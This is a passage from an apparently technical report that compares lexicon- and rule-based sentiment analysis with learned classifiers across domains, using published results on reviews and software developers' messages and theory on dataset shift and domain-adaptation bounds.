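The bigger weakness is that they tested only one learned model, and it had never trained on full reviews. Older results on film reviews suggest how much this matters. Pang and Lee's classifier, trained on full reviews from the same collection, reached 87%, so the network's transfer drop was roughly 23 points. Aue and Gamon's support vector machine, trained on full-length book reviews, reached 72% on what appears to be the same collection, within about 2 points of the tree rules despite the difference in topic.

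The network did no better than Andreevskaia and Bergler's naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that was also trained on film sentences and scored 67% on full film reviews. The result is therefore weak evidence that symbolic systems handle new topics better, and stronger evidence that a model trained on sentences can fail on long reviews.

It is also a realistic test of using a trained model without retraining it. Someone with unlabelled film reviews in 2017 could reasonably have chosen a network trained on film reviews with a published accuracy of 85%. They would have got 64%, and a dictionary with four kinds of rule would have been more accurate. SentiBench found much the same on a wider range of texts. The simplest protection is to label a sample by hand. With 100 reviews, the standard error is about 5 points, which is small enough to reveal a fall from 85% to 64%.

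### Five Iberian languages

Vilares, Garcia and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Syntactic Iberian Polarity Classification*, adapted the rules to Spanish, Catalan, Galician, Basque and Portuguese, using one parser and one set of operations for all five languages. With a separate lexicon for each language, the rules added between 3.5 points in Catalan and almost 16 in Spanish. The rules added 6 points in Basque even though the parser got only 62% of Basque links right, which is further evidence that the system can work with poor parses.

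They also ran LinguaKit, a toolkit with a learned sentiment classifier, on three of the languages. The table shows percentage accuracy with the separate lexicons.

| Language | Test texts | LinguaKit | Tree rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Long reviews | 58.75 | 75.75 |
| Galician | Machine translations of the Spanish reviews | 50.25 | 73.00 |
| Portuguese | Sentences from comments on newspaper articles | 60.55 | 67.35 |

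The rules scored higher in all three comparisons, but Vilares and colleagues note that LinguaKit was meant for tweets. The rules led by 17 and 23 points on the long reviews and by only 7 on the Portuguese sentences. This study therefore has the same problem as the first one, since the learned model had to classify texts much longer than those it was built for. The Galician reviews were also machine translations, with about 6% of the words left untranslated. On real Galician tweets, the symbolic system scored between 62% and 65%.

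### Mexican tourist reviews

In 2023 the symbolic system competed against learned models in a setting that favoured them, the Rest-Mex competition for systems that analyse Spanish-language tourist texts. That year's data came from TripAdvisor reviews of hotels, restaurants and attractions in Mexico, Cuba and Colombia. Entrants had to predict each review's rating from one to five stars.

*Experimenting with UD Adaptation of an Unsupervised Rule-based Approach for Sentiment Analysis* (Kellert, Uz Zaman and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry that used a simplified version of the system with the Spanish SO-CAL dictionary and scored 56%. The best entry scored 75%, and a RoBERTa-based entry that Alonso-Mencía (2023) describes in *Unlocking Sentiments* scored 74%. Both were trained on labelled reviews from the same collection.

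Alonso-Mencía counted 157,095 five-star reviews among the 251,702 training reviews, or 62%. If the test reviews had a similar mix, a baseline that always predicted five stars would have scored about 6 points higher than the rules' 56%.

The symbolic system also had to turn sentence scores into a label for the whole review. Kellert and colleagues give the example of a hotel review whose five sentences score −1, 2, −1, 1 and −4. On their scale, the mean of −0.6 converts to three stars and the most extreme score, −4, converts to one star. They used the most extreme score. When a review's title contained a sentiment word, they scored only the title.

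On titles from one-star and five-star reviews, the system scored 62% and VADER 27%. But they classified VADER's output as positive or negative only if the corresponding score was above 0.7. Their own example of strong praise, "VADER is VERY SMART, handsome, and FUNNY!!!", scores 0.767, so a title with ordinary praise could easily score below 0.7. The 27% reflects this threshold at least as much as VADER's rules.

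They also mention an error that is a particular problem in this domain. The dictionary gives "vieja" ("old") a negative score, so a tourist's mention of Habana Vieja, the old town of Havana, counts as negative sentiment.

### The 2026 test with RoBERTa

In *A syntax-injected approach for faster and more accurate sentiment analysis* (2024; final version January 2026), Imran, Kellert and Gómez-Rodríguez used Rest-Mex again, this time with a faster parser. On a graphics card, their system processed about 182 sentences a second, compared with 110 for RoBERTa and 55 for the same rules with a standard parser.

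RoBERTa was much more accurate. On 107,863 test reviews without their titles, it predicted the right number of stars for 68.75%, compared with 42.81% for the rules with SO-CAL's dictionary. Much of this gap comes from judging how strong an opinion is. "Muy buena" ("very good") scores 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, but the system predicts five stars, the most common rating, only for scores above 3. When Imran and colleagues merged the ratings into negative, neutral and positive, the same rules and dictionary scored 91.86% on 10,000 reviews from the training set. VADER, now with a much lower threshold, scored 91.23%. These figures are high partly because most of the reviews are positive. There is no three-class result for RoBERTa to compare them with.

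The rules predicted star ratings far more accurately with a different dictionary. It contained words from the titles of the training reviews, but only those whose star ratings varied little. "Excellent" would qualify, while "holidays" would not because it appears in the titles of both good and bad reviews. Accuracy rose from 42.81% to 59.55%, still 9 points behind RoBERTa. The rules hadn't changed, but the dictionary now depended on thousands of ratings from the target domain, so the system was partly learned.

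On 1,393 English hotel reviews from another source, most of them one sentence long, the rules scored 78.89% and VADER 69.92%. When the rules used VADER's dictionary, they scored 76.16%, so about 6 points of the 9-point difference came from something other than the dictionary. This supports the earlier finding that a parse improves a symbolic system, and extends it to short texts.

None of these later tests measures how well a learned model performs on a new domain, although the papers often mention the subject. Kellert and colleagues cite the 2017 comparison as evidence that learned models are less robust across domains, languages and datasets, but that comparison tested the network only on English. Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues also cite it, in a 2024 plan to test their own systems across domains. Imran and colleagues had most of what they needed for a new comparison: a RoBERTa model trained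 on long Spanish tourist reviews, and 1,252 short Spanish hotel reviews from a different source, on which the rules scored 80.51%. But they report RoBERTa's accuracy only on Rest-Mex.

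## Tests on software developers' messages

Several research groups have tested how well learned classifiers transfer between sources of messages written by software developers. Researchers analyse these messages to study, for example, how developers' emotions affect the time they take to fix faults. Most of the messages come from GitHub, where developers comment on code changes; Jira, where they track faults and tasks; and Stack Overflow, a site for technical questions and answers. *Sentiment Analysis Tools in Software Engineering* (2025), a survey first published in 2022, counted 33 uses of data from Stack Overflow, 27 from Jira and 26 from GitHub.

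Each platform has thousands of hand-labelled messages, so researchers can train a classifier on one platform's messages and test it on another's. The writers and the subject stay much the same, so this is a smaller change than going from film reviews to survey comments. The test is also realistic, because people often have no labelled messages from the platform they want to study and use a tool built for a different one.

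### Four tools and three platforms

Novielli, Calefato and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Use SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools in a Cross-Platform Setting?*, compared four tools made for software engineering, two symbolic and two learned:

- SentiStrength-SE is a symbolic tool, a version of SentiStrength with a lexicon and rules adapted to technical text.
- DEVA is also symbolic. It has a general lexicon and a technical one, and borrows some of SentiStrength-SE's rules.
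- Senti4SD is a learned classifier. Its features are n-grams, information from sentiment lexicons, and word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words' meanings.
- SentiCR is a learned classifier that uses only the words in a message, which it combines in a series of decision trees.

The three datasets differ in their mix of classes:

| Platform | Messages | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
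|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 7,122 | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Jira | 5,869 | 19% | 67% | 14% |
| Stack Overflow | 4,423 | 35% | 38% | 27% |

All three sets of labels are based on the same psychological model of emotions. Love and joy count as positive; anger, sadness and fear count as negative; and a message without emotion counts as neutral.

Novielli and colleagues set aside 30% of each dataset for testing. They trained both learned tools on the other 70% of one platform's data, tested them on all three test sets, and repeated this for each platform. The symbolic tools ran unchanged on the same test sets.

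The main measure was macro F1. For each class, F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, the share of that class's texts that the tool labels correctly. Macro F1 is the average over the three classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A tool that labelled every Jira message neutral would have 67% accuracy but a macro F1 of 27 out of 100.

### Scores within and across platforms

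The table gives macro F1 out of 100. Rows where the two platforms match are in-domain. The fourth column is for Senti4SD without n-grams, a version that Novielli and colleagues tested only across platforms.

| Trained on | Tested on | Senti4SD | Without n-grams | SentiCR | SentiStrength-SE | DEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | GitHub | 92 | – | 82 | 80 | 73 |
| Stack Overflow | GitHub | 73 | 82 | 65 | 80 | 73 |
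| Jira | GitHub | 66 | 69 | 52 | 80 | 73 |
| Stack Overflow | Stack Overflow | 87 | – | 82 | 79 | 78 |
| GitHub | Stack Overflow | 77 | 80 | 69 | 79 | 78 |
| Jira | Stack Overflow | 65 | 65 | 46 | 79 | 78 |
| Jira | Jira | 77 | – | 80 | 78 | 72 |
| GitHub | Jira | 73 | 71 | 77 | 78 | 72 |
| Stack Overflow | Jira | 61 | 71 | 49 | 78 | 72 |

Novielli and colleagues report a score of 80 for Senti4SD when it is trained on Stack Overflow and tested on GitHub, but that row of their table repeats the scores for positive comments. This report uses 73, the average of the three classes.

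When tested on a platform other than the one it was trained on, Senti4SD lost an average of 16 points and SentiCR lost 22. Their average scores in these tests were 69 and 60, compared with 79 for SentiStrength-SE and 74 for DEVA. Novielli and colleagues concluded that the lexicon-based tools outperformed learned ones trained on another platform. This is true of SentiStrength-SE, which beat both standard learned tools in all six transfers, although once by only a point. It is less clearly true of DEVA, because at least one version of a learned tool scored higher in three of the six.

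Removing the n-grams from Senti4SD, which left its lexicon features and word embeddings, raised its average score across platforms from 69 to 73. The n-grams therefore seem to have been the part that transferred badly. When trained on Stack Overflow and tested on GitHub, this version beat both symbolic tools, so a learned classifier can make good use of a lexicon on a new platform.

Novielli and colleagues also read 320 messages that both learned tools had misclassified across platforms. They called about two thirds of these general errors, caused mostly by signs of sentiment that were too rare in the training data. Some of these signs were emoticons, which may appear as ":smiley:" on one platform and ":-)" on another.

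The researchers used Senti4SD to help choose comments for the GitHub dataset, which probably exaggerates the tool's transfer drop there. A random sample contained too few emotional comments, so they trained Senti4SD on the comments already labelled and used it to find others that were likely to be positive or negative. They added those whose labels human readers confirmed without seeing the tool's answer. By their counts, about 3,200 of the 4,100 positive and negative comments entered the dataset this way. Senti4SD's in-domain score of 92 therefore comes partly from comments that a similar model had already classified correctly.

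The symbolic tools also quickly lost their advantage when labelled messages were available. On GitHub and Stack Overflow, Senti4SD beat both even with the smallest training sets that Novielli and colleagues tried, about 250 messages from GitHub and 155 from Stack Overflow. On Jira, a learned tool needed about 1,600 messages to overtake SentiStrength-SE, and then led only slightly.

### How far the symbolic tools were adapted

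SentiStrength-SE and DEVA had both been adapted to developers' language before these tests. SentiStrength-SE uses word values edited by hand to make technical terms such as "support" and "default" neutral, and rules written to correct errors seen on part of the Jira dataset. Novielli and colleagues describe DEVA as optimised on Jira text too. So the GitHub and Stack Overflow rows test both tools on a new platform, but the Jira rows don't.

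SentiStrength-SE scored about the same on all three platforms, but in a later comparison, whether it beat the original SentiStrength varied by platform. Obaidi, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) ran both tools on ten datasets in *Towards Trustworthy Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering*. SentiStrength-SE's macro F1 was 9 and 10 points higher on two Jira datasets, 4 to 8 points higher on three from GitHub, and 1 to 12 points lower on three from Stack Overflow.

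Accuracy rose on all eight of these datasets, probably because the adapted tool labels more messages neutral, which is usually correct but makes it miss more of the rare emotional ones. Adapting a lexicon to one platform can therefore make it worse on another, at least by one measure.

These figures call for some caution, because Obaidi and colleagues report a score of 68 for SentiStrength-SE on the GitHub dataset and don't explain why it differs from the 80 that Novielli and colleagues measured on the same dataset.

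### When the choice of tool changes the conclusion

In *Assessment of off-the-shelf SE-specific sentiment analysis tools*, an extended replication, Novielli, Calefato and colleagues (2021) examined how these errors affect research that relies on the tools. They repeated two earlier studies, one on security discussions on GitHub and one on how to write a successful Stack Overflow question, and changed only the sentiment tool. They used the same four tools as distributed. Although all four were made for developers' messages, the choice of tool could lead to contradictory conclusions when the analysis was fine-grained.

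In the GitHub test set, 29% of comments are negative. Given the precision and recall published in 2020, SentiStrength-SE would label 29% of them negative and DEVA 31%, while Senti4SD and SentiCR, which were trained on Stack Overflow, would label 19% and 13%. A study that compared the negativity of GitHub comments with another figure could therefore easily reach different conclusions depending on the tool.

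Symbolic tools can also disagree with each other. SentiStrength-SE and DEVA gave different labels to 22% of the GitHub comments, and for 7% of the comments one tool chose positive and the other negative. Their totals for each label are close only because many of these differences cancel out.

### Pretrained networks on the same platforms

*An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Sentiment Detection Tools for Software Engineering* (Uddin, Alamin and Das, 2023) repeated the comparison with three neural networks. The table compares the macro F1 of the best one, a version of BERT, with that of SentiStrength-SE. The SentiStrength-SE scores differ slightly from the earlier ones because Uddin and colleagues tested on whole datasets.

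| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, in-domain | BERT, transferred | SentiStrength-SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | GitHub | 92 | 77 | 78 |
| Jira | GitHub | 92 | 65 | 78 |
| GitHub | Stack Overflow | 88 | 85 | 79 |
| Jira | Stack Overflow | 88 | 76 | 79 |
| GitHub | Jira | 83 | 77 | 79 |
| Stack Overflow | Jira | 83 | 78 | 79 |

BERT's mean transfer drop was 11 points, smaller than that of Senti4SD or SentiCR in 2020. SentiStrength-SE still scored higher in five of the six transfers, but by only 1 to 3 points in four of them. Pretraining seems to matter more than using a neural network as such. A network with pretrained word embeddings but no pretrained language model averaged about 62 across platforms, well below Senti4SD's 69. (The rerun of Senti4SD also gave 73 for Stack Overflow to GitHub, which supports the corrected figure above.)

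The symbolic tool's lead over BERT comes entirely from the two transfers that used the Jira training set, in which two thirds of the messages are neutral. In the other four transfers, both average about 79.

A classifier trained on Jira tends to label messages neutral. On GitHub, the Jira-trained BERT found only 43% of the negative comments and 51% of the positive ones, but about 90% of its negative and positive labels were right. About 91% of its errors were emotional comments labelled neutral. This looks more like a badly placed cut-off than a failure to interpret GitHub's language. A symbolic system has the advantage of having no training set from which to learn this bias. However, the mix of classes can't fully explain the errors, because SentiCR balances its training data with artificial examples of the rarer classes and did even worse when trained on Jira.

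Differences in vocabulary don't explain the pattern either. Uddin and colleagues measured the similarity of the datasets' word frequencies on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Every pair scored at least 0.93, and GitHub and Jira scored 0.96. This measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why BERT lost 27 points when it moved from Jira to GitHub but only 6 when it moved from GitHub to Jira. Vocabulary probably matters for larger changes, since BERT trained on tweets about airlines, with a similarity of at most 0.74, scored only 51 to 65 on the developers' messages.

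### Losses that come from the labels

Another explanation is that people labelled similar messages differently. Uddin and colleagues read 400 messages that both BERT and SEntiMoji, a network pretrained on emojis, had misclassified across platforms, and attributed 29% of these errors to subjective annotation, the largest category. In the Jira dataset, for example, "+1 looks good." is labelled neutral but "+1 great job pat." is labelled positive.

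Some differences between the datasets are more systematic. Novielli and colleagues had already noticed that in the Jira dataset, fault reports are often labelled negative and "thanks for the patch" positive, while in the other two datasets both kinds of message are usually labelled neutral unless the writer clearly expresses emotion. The Jira dataset came from research on how sentiment relates to the time taken to fix faults, which may explain its labels.

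An invented example shows how this lowers measured transfer. Platforms A and B each have 100 test messages, 20 of which just say "Thank you". Annotators on A label these positive, and annotators on B label them neutral. Suppose a learned classifier gets 72 of the other 80 right on both platforms, wherever it was trained. Its score on B is 92% if it was trained on B and 72% if it was trained on A. The 20-point drop comes entirely from the different labels for "Thank you", and a classifier trained on B and tested on A shows the same drop.

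Suppose a lexicon gives "thank" a positive value and also gets 72 of the other 80 right. It scores 92% on A and 72% on B, an average of 82%, while the transferred classifier averages 72%. The lexicon's fixed rule matches one of the two conventions, but a classifier trained on one platform and tested on the other always applies the wrong one. Disagreement between datasets can therefore give a symbolic system a lead that has nothing to do with how well it classifies language.

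Inconsistent labels within a dataset also affect classifiers trained on that dataset. If the annotators on B had labelled a random half of the thanks positive and the other half neutral, any system that gave all the thanks the same label would lose 10 points on B. A classifier trained on B would lose as much as one trained on A, so the inconsistency would cause no transfer drop and give the lexicon no advantage.

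Uddin and colleagues collected about 2,700 messages containing "thanks", "thank you" or "sorry". On Jira, BERT misclassified 37.5% of them when trained on Jira and about 36% when trained elsewhere. On GitHub, it misclassified 9.3% when trained on GitHub and 4% to 6% when trained elsewhere. So inconsistent labels for polite messages lower the scores on Jira, but they can't explain why BERT did worse after changing platform.

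The 29% also doesn't measure how much of the transfer drop comes from labeling differences, because the sample includes messages that the networks might have misclassified in-domain too. Labeling differences in other kinds of message, such as fault reports, may also contribute to the drop. Measuring their effect would require relabeling all three datasets under one set of rules and running the transfers again.

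Uddin and colleagues argue that inconsistent labels harm learned tools more because they affect both training and testing. The invented example supports this for differences between datasets. Uddin and colleagues' own error analysis shows a smaller contrast between the tools. Of 93 sampled SentiStrength-SE errors, they attributed 19% to inconsistent labelling rules, chiefly for politeness, and 16% to subjective annotation, a total of 35%. For the two networks, subjective annotation and politeness together made up 36%. The largest category for SentiStrength-SE was technical language, at 39%, compared with 12% for the networks.

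### Newer models and more datasets

Later tests mostly train and test on the same dataset. An exception is *On the Limitations of Combining Sentiment Analysis Tools in a Cross-Platform Setting* (2025), which combined several pretrained tools with different datasets to try to improve performance across platforms. Obaidi and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that combining tools or datasets has not consistently helped. Uddin and colleagues had tried seven ways of combining tools' labels by voting, and the best beat the strongest single tool in only three of the six transfers, by no more than 4 points.

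Obaidi and colleagues retrained their learned tools on each of the ten datasets, so their results don't measure transfer, but they show how much a symbolic tool's scores vary from one dataset to another. SentiStrength-SE, the symbolic tool, averaged 62 and ranged from 42 to 83. SetFit, a method for training a classifier on top of a pretrained language model, averaged 80 and ranged from 58 to 96. The symbolic tool's spread was 41 points, slightly more than SetFit's 38.

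SentiStrength-SE scored 42, its lowest score, on one Stack Overflow dataset and 78 on another. In the first dataset, 79% of the messages are labelled neutral, and Novielli and colleagues criticise the labels because the annotators relied on their own impressions instead of a model of emotions. Since the tool and the platform were the same, the 36-point difference must come from how people chose and labelled the messages. SetFit, which could learn each dataset's labels, scored 80 and 83 on the two.

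Obaidi and colleagues nevertheless recommend both SetFit and SentiStrength-SE for messages that resemble none of the known platforms. The 41-point spread in SentiStrength-SE's scores is a poor basis for recommending it. Obaidi's team also cites research in which people's judgments matched the official labels as little as 62.5% of the time, so a low score doesn't always mean that a tool misread the message.

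Large language models can label messages without any labelled examples, so like a lexicon they have no training platform in the usual sense. Saifullah, Azmain and Hye (2025), in *Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on three datasets. Without further training it scored 72 on the GitHub dataset, below the 78 to 80 that Uddin and Novielli and their colleagues measured for SentiStrength-SE. On the Stack Overflow dataset where SentiStrength-SE scored 42, it scored 71. On a set of Jira comments with no neutral class, its F1 was 92 for positive comments and 70 for negative ones, an average of 81. (The published average of 54 includes a zero for the missing class.)

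Further training on labelled messages raised GPT-4o-mini's score on GitHub from 72 to 93. On Stack Overflow the score fell from 71 to 22, because the retrained model recognised none of the neutral messages, which make up most of that dataset. Missing all of them suggests a fault in the run. Saifullah and colleagues trained and tested each version on the same dataset, so they did not measure how the extra training affects performance on another platform.

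Results for newer models are also mixed. *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (2026), a literature review, describes an experiment on detecting emotions in developers' messages, in which BERT-based models beat large language models that were given no examples. *Exploring Indicators of Developers' Sentiment Perceptions in Student Software Projects* (2026) cites evidence that even strong pretrained models are not the best choice on every dataset, and that existing German tools do poorly on 5,949 statements from a German developer forum. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so its score of 72 on GitHub is weak evidence of how a current large language model would compare with SentiStrength-SE.

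## What theory predicts when the domain changes

Moving from Jira to GitHub changes the mix of messages, the share of negative messages and the labelling rules all at once. If we consider each change separately, we can predict its effect on a learned classifier and on a lexicon.

### Three kinds of change

Let x be a text and y its label. The joint distribution that defines a domain then factors in two ways:

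p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

Here p(x) is the mix of texts and p(y) is the class balance. p(y | x) is the probability that a given text is positive or negative, and p(x | y) describes how people word the texts of each class. Below, q marks whichever part differs in the new domain.

Under what researchers call covariate shift, only the mix of texts changes, so the new domain is q(x) · p(y | x). González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the example of Twitter raising its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. Long tweets became more common, but that didn't make positive opinions more or less likely. Covariate shift harms a learned classifier because texts that are now common were rare in training, so many of their words have poor weights or none. It harms a lexicon when the new texts contain fewer of its words, as headlines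 did for SO-CAL.

If only the class balance changes, the new domain is q(y) · p(x | y), usually called label shift. Suppose that a manufacturer fixes a faulty kettle and the share of positive reviews rises from 50% to 80%, while happy and unhappy customers write as they did before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show that any fixed classifier then keeps the same recall for each class. Its accuracy is

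q(positive) · R₊ + q(negative) · R₋,

where R₊ and R₋ are the two recalls. With SO-CAL's recalls on film reviews, 63% and 89%, accuracy is 76% when the classes are equal. With 80% positive reviews, it would be 0.8 × 63 + 0.2 × 89 = 68%, although no word has changed its meaning.

The same arithmetic applies to a learned classifier, whose cut-off also depends on the class balance of its training data. In naive Bayes, that balance determines the term log [P(positive) / P(negative)]. A lexicon has no such term, but its cut-off at zero can be just as badly placed. In *Modular Domain Adaptation* (2022), adjusting the cut-off with 250 texts from each new domain raised one lexicon's accuracy from 68.0% to 70.6%.

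Label shift also distorts estimates of the share of positive reviews. González and colleagues trained logistic regression on 5,000 Amazon reviews and varied the share of positive ones in training and testing. When the two shares were equal, the estimate from counting the classifier's positive labels was off by 3.5 percentage points on average. When they were 50 points apart, the error was about 17 points, and in the most extreme case 74.

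A simple formula can correct the count. If F is the share of negative texts that the classifier labels positive, then

true share = (share labelled positive − F) / (R₊ − F).

SO-CAL would label 37% of the balanced film reviews positive. With the rates measured on film reviews, the formula gives (37 − 11) / (63 − 11) = 50%, which is correct. With the rates measured on camera reviews, it would give (37 − 30) / (91 − 30), or about 11%. The correction fails because the two domains differ in how reviewers write, not only in class balance.

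When words signal a different sentiment in the new domain, the distribution of texts p(x) stays the same but the distribution of labels given the text changes to q(y | x). Most researchers call this concept shift, though *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) confusingly calls it label shift. That paper gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. The different labels for "thank you" in developers' messages are another example. Concept shift harms both learned and symbolic classifiers. A learned classifier applies the weights from its training domain, and if a word has opposite polarities in two domains, a lexicon with one value per word must be wrong in one of them. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that concept shift is the main cause of lost performance in a wide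 range of real cases.

### Class balance in two shopping apps

Arora, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalization in E-Commerce App Sentiment Analysis*, attribute a large transfer loss to class balance. They collected about 1.35 million English reviews of the Amazon India and Flipkart shopping apps and used the star ratings as labels. Amazon has 1.6 positive reviews for each negative one, and Flipkart has 5.3.

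They tested a linear SVM, a recurrent neural network called a GRU, and RoBERTa. The table gives macro F1 out of 100.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Reported in-domain score | Score on the other platform | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Amazon | Flipkart | 90.1 | 82.1 | −8.0 |
| GRU | Amazon | Flipkart | 90.3 | 83.5 | −6.8 |
| RoBERTa | Amazon | Flipkart | 91.7 | 83.8 | −7.9 |
| SVM | Flipkart | Amazon | 90.1 | 88.5 | −1.6 |
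| GRU | Flipkart | Amazon | 90.3 | 90.5 | +0.2 |
| RoBERTa | Flipkart | Amazon | 83.4 | 90.5 | +7.2 |

All three models lost 7 to 8 points when trained on Amazon and tested on Flipkart, and little or nothing in the other direction. Arora and colleagues conclude that class imbalance in the training platform's data is the main obstacle to transfer.

A change in class balance can lower macro F1. A classifier with 90% recall on both classes, whether learned or lexicon-based, would score about 5.6 points lower on Flipkart's mix of positive and negative reviews than on Amazon's. Negative reviews are rarer on Flipkart, so a larger share of the classifier's negative labels would be wrong.

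But label shift alone doesn't explain the errors, because it would lower the precision of the negative labels and leave recall unchanged. On Flipkart, the models trained on Amazon found only 55% to 60% of the negative reviews, and their F1 scores imply that roughly nine in ten of their negative labels were right. RoBERTa couldn't have scored 91.7 on Amazon with recall that low, so its recall must have fallen. Flipkart's negative reviews must therefore differ from Amazon's in wording, or in how well the stars match the text.

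RoBERTa's results are further evidence against class imbalance in the training data as the explanation. Arora and colleagues trained one version on each platform's reviews, 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative, yet RoBERTa's performance fell as much as the SVM's from Amazon to Flipkart.

The in-domain scores also make the losses hard to interpret. For the SVM and the GRU, those scores come from models trained and tested on both platforms together. RoBERTa trained on Flipkart scored 83.4 on Flipkart, about the same as the version trained on Amazon. The two scores come from different samples of reviews, one of them balanced, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that Flipkart reviews are harder to classify whichever platform the model was trained on, and that the drop due to transfer is smaller than 7 or 8 points.

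### Why counting words can work

A lexicon needs no training, but it still relies on assumptions about the texts. Eisenstein (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning for Lexicon-Based Classification*, shows that counting positive and negative words is the same as naive Bayes under four assumptions:

- Positive and negative texts are equally common.
- Words outside the lexicon are equally frequent in both classes.
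- Every lexicon word is equally predictive, meaning that it is (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) times as frequent in texts of its own class as in the other class, for some γ between 0 and 1.
- The positive and negative lists make up equal shares of ordinary text.

Suppose that a word has a base frequency of μ. In texts of its own class, its frequency is (1 + γ)μ, and in texts of the other class it is (1 − γ)μ. Naive Bayes adds the logarithm of the ratio between these frequencies for every positive word and subtracts it for every negative word. The base frequencies cancel. The class-balance term is zero by the first assumption, and the words outside the lexicon add nothing by the second. The fourth makes the word frequencies add up to one in both classes. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative words in a text, the score is

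(n₊ − n₋) · log [(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)].

The logarithm is a positive constant, so the score is above zero exactly when n₊ > n₋. The best possible decision is therefore to count the positive and negative words and choose the class with the larger count, and more labelled text could not improve on it.

Under these assumptions, each lexicon word in a text agrees with the text's label with probability p = (1 + γ) / 2. If γ is 0.5, positive words are three times as frequent in positive texts as in negative ones, and p is 0.75. A text with a single lexicon word then gets the right label 75% of the time. With five independent words, the majority is right if at least three agree with the label:

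10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237 = 0.897.

If five words are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If γ falls to 0.2, each word is right 60% of the time and the majority vote is right about 68% of the time.

Even though a lexicon's weights never change, its accuracy therefore stays the same in a new domain only if its coverage and the reliability of its words do too. In this example, accuracy falls by 15 points when a text contains one lexicon word instead of five, and by 21 points when the words are right 60% of the time instead of 75%.

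For longer texts, Eisenstein approximates the accuracy by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, with

z ≥ γ √m,

where m is the expected number of lexicon words in the text. With the average film review's 64 sentiment words, each right only 60% of the time, z would be 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 and the accuracy about 95%, far above SO-CAL's 76%. Eisenstein found that longer texts were harder to classify on all four datasets tested, the opposite of the prediction.

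The independence assumption probably fails worst. A reviewer who describes a murder uses many negative words for the same reason, so the twentieth adds much less information than the first. The 90% in the five-word example is therefore too high for real text.

Word counting also wrongly assumes that all words in the lexicon are equally predictive, which gives learned classifiers an advantage in-domain. Eisenstein measured AUC, the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one. On 2,000 film reviews, word counting reached 0.765, while logistic regression trained on reviews from the same collection reached 0.914. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 0.820 and 0.897.

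Unlabelled text is enough to close part of this gap. A reliable positive word should seldom occur in the same text as negative words, so Eisenstein used such co-occurrences to estimate a separate γ for each word. This raised AUC to 0.824 on the film reviews and 0.836 on the Amazon reviews. Somebody could therefore apply the method to kettle reviews before labelling any.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

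Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive a limit on how badly a transferred classifier can do. A training program chooses a classifier h from a set H, such as all linear classifiers with 1,600 n-gram features. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

- ε_T(h) is the share of texts that h gets wrong in the target domain T.
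- ε_S(h) is the same error rate in the source domain S, where the training texts came from.
- d(S, T) measures how different the domains look to the classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some share of the source texts and some share of the target texts, and d is twice the largest possible difference between those shares.
- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve.

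To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target texts. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their disagreement rate on source texts, and the source rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

A change in the mix of texts can raise d, while concept shift can raise λ. Training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts gives an approximation of d from unlabelled text alone. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), estimating λ usually requires some labelled target text.

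Ben-David and colleagues expected λ to be small for product reviews because they thought a "universal sentiment classifier" probably exists, with large positive weights on all positive words and large negative weights on all negative ones, whatever the product. Such a classifier is in effect a very good lexicon. But training only on film reviews does not favor it, because weights on words such as "2" and "plot" lower the error on films.

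The bound is also very loose. If the source error is 10%, ½ d is 15% and λ is 12%, it guarantees only that the target error is at most 37%. In an experiment with clothing reviews as the target, the estimated distance from book or DVD reviews alone was above one half, so the bound was numerically uninformative. Training on more distant domains did lead to higher error, as the theory predicts.

For a lexicon fixed in advance, the bound gives no information at all. The set H then contains one classifier, L, which can't disagree with itself, so d is zero. That may look like a guarantee of robustness, but λ is now ε_S(L) + ε_T(L), and the bound becomes

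ε_T(L) ≤ 2ε_S(L) + ε_T(L).

This is true of every classifier, including one that always predicts "positive". Ben-David and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that applies to any single classifier, whether its weights are fixed or learned. Neither bound supports the claim that lexicons transfer better.

### When a lexicon should win

A fixed lexicon can't pick up accidental patterns from a training corpus, but it can't learn the useful ones either. An experiment in *Hidden Covariate Shift* (2019) deliberately built a misleading pattern into its training data. Of the reviews from one Amazon category, 80% were positive, compared with 20% from another, so a classifier could predict sentiment from words that merely identified the product. The target data lacked this pattern. For one pair of categories, accuracy was 71.1% without adaptation and between 75.8% and 78.1% with three adaptation methods.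 Real corpora also contain such patterns. For example, a naive Bayes classifier trained on film reviews in *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) relied heavily on actors' names.

Whether the accidents outweigh the useful signals depends on their relative size. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, analyse a similar trade-off between linear and flexible models. Their algebra can be adapted to a lexicon and a learned classifier that both predict a numerical sentiment score:

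ideal score in the target domain = L + c + t

learned classifier's score = L + c + s + e

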